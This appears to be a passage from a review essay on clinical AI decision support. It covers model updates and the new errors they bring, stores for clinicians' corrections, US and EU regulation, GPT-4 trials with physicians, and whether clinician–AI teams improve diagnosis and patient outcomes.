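Both updates are equally accurate, but B makes 12 new errors and A makes two. Suppose doctors had stopped checking the output for patients with healthy kidneys because the old version was always right about them. If B's new errors fall in that group, most of those errors will reach patients. B also corrects 17 of the old version's errors, but this may help less than it seems to, because doctors were already checking the output for the kinds of patient the old version got wrong.

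Developers should not choose an update on compatibility alone, because an exact copy of the old model would score 1 and fix none of its errors. They should also report the share of old errors that the update fixes, which is 35% for A and 85% for B. If they release B, the notice to users should describe the patients for whom B is less reliable than the old model. A notice that said only "Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%" would encourage doctors to check the system's output less.

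*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) adapts the idea to pairs of patients, because a risk score isn't simply right or wrong about one patient. In each pair, one patient had the outcome and the other did not, and a model orders the pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. The compatibility score is the share of the old model's correctly ordered pairs that the new model also orders correctly.

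Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, show how an average can still hide a group that fares worse after an update. They added laboratory results to a model that predicts, three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. Some patients had no results by then. The researchers compared this update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs, using 78,475 visits to one hospital and 100,000 to another.

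If staff reviewed the 20% of visits with the highest scores, the update would identify more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it would identify only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At the second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The update had no new measurements for these patients, who now competed for places on the list with tested patients whose scores had risen. A seriously ill patient who hasn't been tested yet could therefore drop off the list without any explanation on the screen.

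To fix this, the researchers reserved the same share of the list for untested patients as those patients would have had after ordinary retraining, in effect giving the two groups separate alert thresholds. This recovered most or all of the loss with almost no downside. The study used past records, so it does not show how staff would have responded to either list, but any hospital can run the same comparison before it adds a data source.

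Retraining a model on the same data can change individual patients' predictions without changing overall performance, according to a study cited by Siddappa and colleagues. They also cite work by Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) in which repeated retraining changed predictions more for some social groups than for others.

### Keeping most corrections out of the model

Letting fewer corrections reach the model is one way to reduce these risks. Zhu proposes storing corrections in separate layers in his plan for systems that outline organs and tumours on scans.

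In the first layer, a clinician's correction can change the outline and adjust the system for the rest of that patient's scan, after which the system discards the adjustment. A separate monitor checks each change and restores the previous state if the change does harm. The monitor's settings stay fixed, and it never learns from the corrections. Zhu wants developers to report how often the monitor reverses a change, because one that never does may not be working.

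The second layer carries lessons from one patient to another. It does not store patients' outlines, because a hospital may see a rare condition only once or twice, which is too few to learn from. Instead it stores recurring errors and the direction of the correction, such as "the outline spills into a bright structure next to the organ, so pull it back". The same error can occur in many diseases, so examples accumulate faster. Staff update this layer in batches and audit each one. What enters it depends on who has made the correction:

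| Pattern of corrections | What the system does with them |
|---|---|
| Several clinicians independently make the same correction | Adds it to the shared layer |
| One clinician makes it repeatedly and others do not | Applies it only for that clinician |
| Someone makes it once | Discards it after the case |
| Clinicians repeatedly correct in opposite directions | Sends similar cases to an expert or a panel |

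These rules would keep a slip or one doctor's habit from changing the output for everyone. They would also delay learning from a hospital's only specialist in a disease, as Zhu acknowledges. Like a majority vote, they would let through a mistake that several clinicians share.

The rules work better for corrections that depend on judgement than for plain faults. An analyst could confirm the potassium error from one patient's chart, and waiting for several doctors to report it would only allow more false alerts. Zhu's proposal comes with no data, so it is still unknown whether lessons stored this way would improve the outlines for later patients.

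### What US and European rules require

In the United States, the first question is whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support for clinicians. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on it. The agency explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The digoxin rule would probably qualify for the exemption, but an X-ray classifier would not. The exemption does not require a way to correct the software's advice.

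A significant change to the model in a regulated device can require a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, first issued in final form in December 2024, asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A plan could cover yearly retraining on new scans, but not a hospital doctor's unplanned edit to the model, however sensible, so the doctor would normally have to send that edit to the manufacturer as feedback.

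Under the decision-support criterion in separate federal rules, certified electronic health records must let users give feedback on rule-based interventions and let the hospital export it with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement does not cover predictive models, which are harder for a clinician to check. In December 2025, the health department proposed cutting back its certification rules, including the requirement to supply "model cards", which describe how a predictive model was developed and tested. A hospital that wants to be able to export feedback on any kind of model would be safer writing that into its contract with the supplier.

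Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments were free to disregard the labels, but most saw no reason to. Article 14 therefore protects patients only if someone also gives the overseers evidence of how the system has performed.

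These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

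## Whether collaboration improves decisions and care

A trial of a decision-support system should compare the clinician alone, the system alone, and the two together. It should compare them on the quality of decisions, such as how often the diagnosis is right, and then on patient outcomes, such as how many patients recover.

Researchers who leave out the system alone can show that it helps clinicians, but not that clinicians add anything to it. If *C* is the clinician's accuracy, *A* the system's and *T* the accuracy of the two together, there are two results to report:

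benefit to the clinician = *T* − *C*

complementarity = *T* − (the larger of *C* and *A*)

Complementarity is positive only when the team does better than both of its members. Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 66 | 9 |
| Clinician wrong | 19 | 6 |

The clinician is right in 75 cases and the system in 85. Both are right in 66 cases, and exactly one is right in another 28. If the clinician picks the right side in half of those 28, the team gets 80 cases right, five more than the clinician alone and five fewer than the system. A team's success therefore depends on how well it settles disagreements, and here the clinician has to pick the right side in at least 20 of the 28 to beat the system.

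Better decisions do not always help patients. An earlier diagnosis of sepsis saves nobody if the antibiotics arrive no sooner.

### Why trust and agreement are weak measures

Many studies measure whether clinicians trust the system or accept its advice, which is easier than measuring whether decisions and care improve. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Their position paper draws partly on the sepsis study in which half the clinicians negotiated with the advice.

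Counting advice only as accepted or rejected misses partial acceptance, such as when a doctor follows the advice on fluid but not on vasopressors. Experiments can also give a system a role it will not have on the ward. A doctor in a study reads the advice before deciding, but a real alert may appear after the doctor has entered the order.

The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's job. In an experiment, researchers count a wrong diagnosis from the system as misleading, but on a ward it might lead the doctor to order a test that reveals the right one. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for the system, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

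In the radiotherapy study *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians chose doses for past patients, saw an AI system's recommendation, and chose again. They changed 57% of their doses for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer. The more closely their final dose matched the recommendation, the more they said they trusted it, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.70. These figures do not show whether the new doses were better. They also do not show whether trust led to agreement or clinicians trusted the advice because they already agreed with it.

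Doctors with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in how well they judge a system's recommendations. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. One doctor accepts 72 of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. Another accepts 79 right ones and one wrong one. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the first doctor follows eight times as many wrong recommendations.

Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep these measures, and the trial with the deliberately biased model shows why. The trial's researchers knew which predictions came from the biased model, so they could measure the harm it did. Reliance is a useful measure when researchers count it separately for right and wrong advice.

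### What 140 studies measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, published between January 2015 and October 2025, in which people and AI shared a healthcare task. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment, 20 screening or triage, and 11 administrative work, and some studies fell into more than one group.

About 86% of the studies reported positive findings, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a finding that users accepted the system could count as positive. Strong and colleagues did not assess the studies' risk of bias, and they think the evidence probably over-represents positive results.

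Only 86 of the 140 studies compared people working with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that did so, 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 could not test for complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies cited by Strong and colleagues, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

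Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 asked participants to rate it, 17 observed behaviour such as overrides, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the system's accuracy. Strong and colleagues recommend using all three methods together.

The review contains little evidence on correction. Eleven studies proposed ways to contest or override the system, compared with 24 that proposed explanations, but proposing a feature does not show whether it works.

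Studies that report time saved can miss work that the system creates. Clinicians have to check its output, deal with false alarms and record their reasons. In one hospital, specialists who prepared records for billing treated the software's suggested codes as a "rough draft" and corrected them one by one.

### Three trials with GPT-4

Researchers at Stanford and other US institutions ran three randomised trials in which physicians worked through written cases with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Graders scored the answers without knowing whether a physician had used AI.

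| Trial | Physicians | Without AI | With AI | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (medians) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (means) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| "Tool to Teammate" (means) | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores (95% confidence interval −4 to +8 percentage points). GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who could use it. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that they tested none of these explanations.

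The management trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested physicians on choosing what to do for a patient, a choice that often has no single right answer. For example, a doctor might biopsy a 2 cm lung nodule at once if the patient is unlikely to return, but only repeat the scan if the patient has a short life expectancy. Physicians received each of the five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers.

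Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time did not explain the gain, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for it. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Adjusting for length may understate the benefit, since a longer answer could include a useful step that GPT-4 had suggested.

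The scoring gave points for every reasonable idea and took none away for bad ones. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the same trial, explain that a score of 40% was therefore neither a pass nor a fail. Reviewers rated harm separately and found little difference. They judged that 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 2.9% of those written without it, and that 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively, had a medium likelihood.

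It is unclear why GPT-4 helped with management and not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists four possible reasons: differences in the tasks, the available information, the scoring and how physicians used the model.

Both trials tested an ordinary chatbot. Physicians could dispute an answer or add a fact, but they knew nothing about the patient beyond the written case. Nothing they typed could improve the system for later patients. The trials therefore provide little evidence about correcting a system's answers and almost none about capturing physicians' knowledge.

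### "Tool to Teammate"

The third trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested a system designed for collaboration. It used the same cases and scoring as the diagnosis trial but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions. The clinician and the model each assessed the case. The model then produced a table of diagnoses showing who had proposed each one, where the two disagreed, and the evidence for and against. The clinician could discuss any of it with the model before submitting a final answer.

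The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the model's assessment first and 43 to write their own first. Those who saw the model's assessment first scored 85%. The others scored 75% before they saw the model's assessment and 82% afterwards. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final score.

Some of the gain from 75% to 82% may come from looking at a case twice. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much. The comparison between 85% and 75% avoids this problem because both groups of physicians were answering for the first time.

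Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier diagnosis trial to the collaborative design, since unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. The design may well have helped, but it is unclear how much, because no trial randomly assigned physicians to the custom system or the ordinary chatbot. Physicians in the later trial were also more used to generative AI (8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). They had watched a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the system, which might have prevented some poor prompts.

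Within a single case, the system met more of the requirements than the ordinary chatbot. Clinicians gave their own assessments, saw a list of disagreements and could correct the model. One participant objected that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) did not have a fever, and GPT-4 accepted the correction. But the correction applied only to that conversation, so the next participant could have seen the same error. The model also left out the joint analysis in 10% of the cases where the clinician answered first.

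Nearly all participants enjoyed using the system, and at least 96% of each group said it increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Among those who answered before seeing the model's output, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

### Who should answer first

The group that saw the model's answer first scored 3.0 points higher overall than the other group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, that group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

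Everett and colleagues suspect that people are more easily persuaded by an answer they see before forming their own. That would have helped clinicians in this trial because GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than unaided clinicians. The same effect would lower clinicians' scores if the system were less accurate than they are. A hospital should therefore compare the system's accuracy with that of its own clinicians before adopting an AI-first workflow.

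Who answered first also affected the model, through the content steering described earlier. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician answered first, but in only 3% when the model did.

The trial therefore changed both whose answer the clinician considered first and whether the model had seen the clinician's answer. A fairer test would, in both groups, have the model answer before it saw the clinician's assessment.

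### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Physicians in a paid one-hour experiment have a reason to use the tool they are given, but a busy emergency doctor may not. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the system.

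Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The time for consultations with other departments was 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .077).

Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at one point in a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later. The odds that a doctor would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

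Yesil blames fatigue for the decline. Fatigue may explain why use fell during a shift, but doctors start each shift afresh, so it does not obviously explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system helped with, in which case using it less could be sensible. Counts of how often doctors opened the software are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

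Finding no adverse events also leaves SHAKED's safety uncertain. Even if doctors had used it for 500 patients, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170.

Yesil describes no way for doctors to correct SHAKED or give it information about a patient. The trial still gives designers reason to be cautious about adding such features, because each correction takes time. A system that depends on doctors' corrections would receive the fewest late in a shift, when tired doctors may also be most likely to miss its errors.

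### Studies that measured patients' health

Only four of the 26 treatment studies in Strong and colleagues' review defined success by patients' clinical outcomes. One, a randomised trial in childhood asthma, measured attacks and asthma control. Another tracked deaths at a hospital that introduced sepsis alerts, adjusting for how ill patients were. The other two concerned software for measuring narrowed heart arteries and for planning brain-tumour surgery. Strong and colleagues did not combine the results because the patients, systems and outcomes had little in common.

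A randomised trial of screening in pregnancy mainly measured how many women doctors found with weakly pumping hearts, compared with usual care, rather than whether the women's health improved. AI used digital stethoscope recordings and heart tracings to identify women who might have the problem, and an ultrasound scan then had to confirm it. Finding more cases is valuable only if treatment then helps those women.

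*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that eight of 20 studies had tested a system live or prospectively. Some reported faster treatment of heart attacks, more appropriate use of antibiotics, or fewer deaths among high-risk patients. Systems tested at several sites performed worse than they had on past records. Most of the studies took place at a single centre, which makes it hard to tell whether a benefit came from the system or from the department's enthusiasm.

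TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, has also been studied prospectively for its effect on patient outcomes at several sites (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022). Sivaraman and colleagues cite it as an example of an alert system, as distinct from an assistant or an expert colleague, and warn against assuming that results for one role apply to another. If an alert saved lives, that would be good evidence for timely warnings but not for letting clinicians edit a model.

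*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examines how much clinicians used a language-model tool built into the health records of Penda Health's primary-care clinics in Kenya, and what influenced their use. The study draws on data from every consultation between February and October 2024 and the views of 42 staff members. Its findings are useful to clinics that want to introduce such a tool, but uptake does not show whether patients recovered sooner or had fewer complications.

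These studies tested whole systems, so any improvement in patients' outcomes could have come from the prediction, its timing or the attention that staff paid to a new project. Researchers have tested SepsisLab and AICare, which were designed for a fuller exchange with clinicians, only on past patients' records.

To find out whether correction itself helps patients, researchers could give many wards the same system and switch on the correction tools in a randomly chosen half. If correction reduced deaths from 10% to 9% of patients, the trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole wards rather than individual patients would increase that number, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. A smaller trial could measure errors that reach patients, such as wrong doses, provided reviewers did not know which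 wards had the correction tools.

### The case for sharing each decision

*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone, because AI recognises patterns across large amounts of data and clinicians understand the patient's circumstances. It cites a study in which AI drafted chest X-ray reports. Reporting became faster and radiologists found more abnormalities, with no loss of overall quality.

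Some evidence suggests that clinicians and models can both benefit from seeing each other's diagnoses. In *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, residents (doctors in specialist training) became more accurate when they saw a strong model's list of diagnoses, and models improved when they received the combined lists of several clinicians. The study was small, and a model can improve this way just by copying a correct answer from the clinicians' lists.

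The GPT-4 trials are the main evidence against a general claim of complementarity. Physicians with GPT-4 did not score higher than GPT-4 alone in any of the three trials. The management trial's comparison was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 9.0 points worse to 7.2 points better for physicians with GPT-4. The gap in the diagnosis trial was too large to dismiss as imprecision.

### The case for dividing the work

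If clinicians add nothing to a system's answer, asking them to review every case uses their time without helping patients. Medical Economics, a trade publication, cites results that support letting systems do more alone. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, and its cost per case was 19.1% lower.

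The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians in hospitals can use all three, so the fourfold difference exaggerates what patients would gain if the system replaced their doctors.

The GPT-4 trials also have a deeper problem. When tested alone, GPT-4 received a written case that already contained the history, examination findings and test results. Clinicians had talked to the patient and decided what was relevant. The model's score therefore measures how well it reasons from information clinicians have gathered and selected, not how well it would manage a patient who walks in with a vague complaint. This supports having clinicians gather the information and a model propose the diagnosis, but not having the model work without clinicians.

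In other divisions of labour, AI does the searching and a person makes the judgement. One system in Strong and colleagues' review compresses an hour of a newborn's brain recording into about five seconds of sound, emphasising the parts most likely to contain a seizure. Listeners judged whether a seizure had occurred about as accurately as experienced specialists reading the full recording. Strong and colleagues conclude that the benefits of AI are clearest for limited tasks like this one, when a clinician makes the final decision.

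Some systems decide high-confidence cases themselves and send the rest to a clinician. Suppose a radiologist reading 1,000 scans would make errors on 3% of 600 easy ones and 10% of 400 hard ones, for a total of 58 errors. If the system decides the easy scans alone with a 2% error rate, the total falls to 52 and the radiologist has 600 fewer scans to read. If the system's error rate on those scans is 5%, the total rises to 70. The total falls only if the system makes fewer errors than the radiologist on the scans it decides, which cannot be determined from its average accuracy over all 1,000 scans.

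Developers can design models to complement clinicians. Everett and colleagues describe work on breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. In that work, Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists are weakest, and to learn when to ask a pathologist. Such a model may score lower on its own than one trained for average accuracy, yet the pathologist and model together could make fewer errors.

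Dividing scans between the system and radiologists makes the other requirements harder to meet. Nobody sees the 600 scans that the system handles alone, so no radiologist can correct its readings, add a missing fact or report a recurring fault. A hospital could have a radiologist read a random 5% of these scans, but in a sample of only 30, the radiologist would expect to find one or two errors at a 5% error rate, and fewer than one at 2%. It could take many batches to tell a safe system from a harmful one. The hospital would learn faster by checking more scans at first and after every update or change of scanner.

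Clinicians could also lose the skill they need for such checks. Strong and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed seldom discussed this risk and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it. If the system handles most of the easy cases, trainees may get too little practice to recognise when it is wrong about the hard ones.
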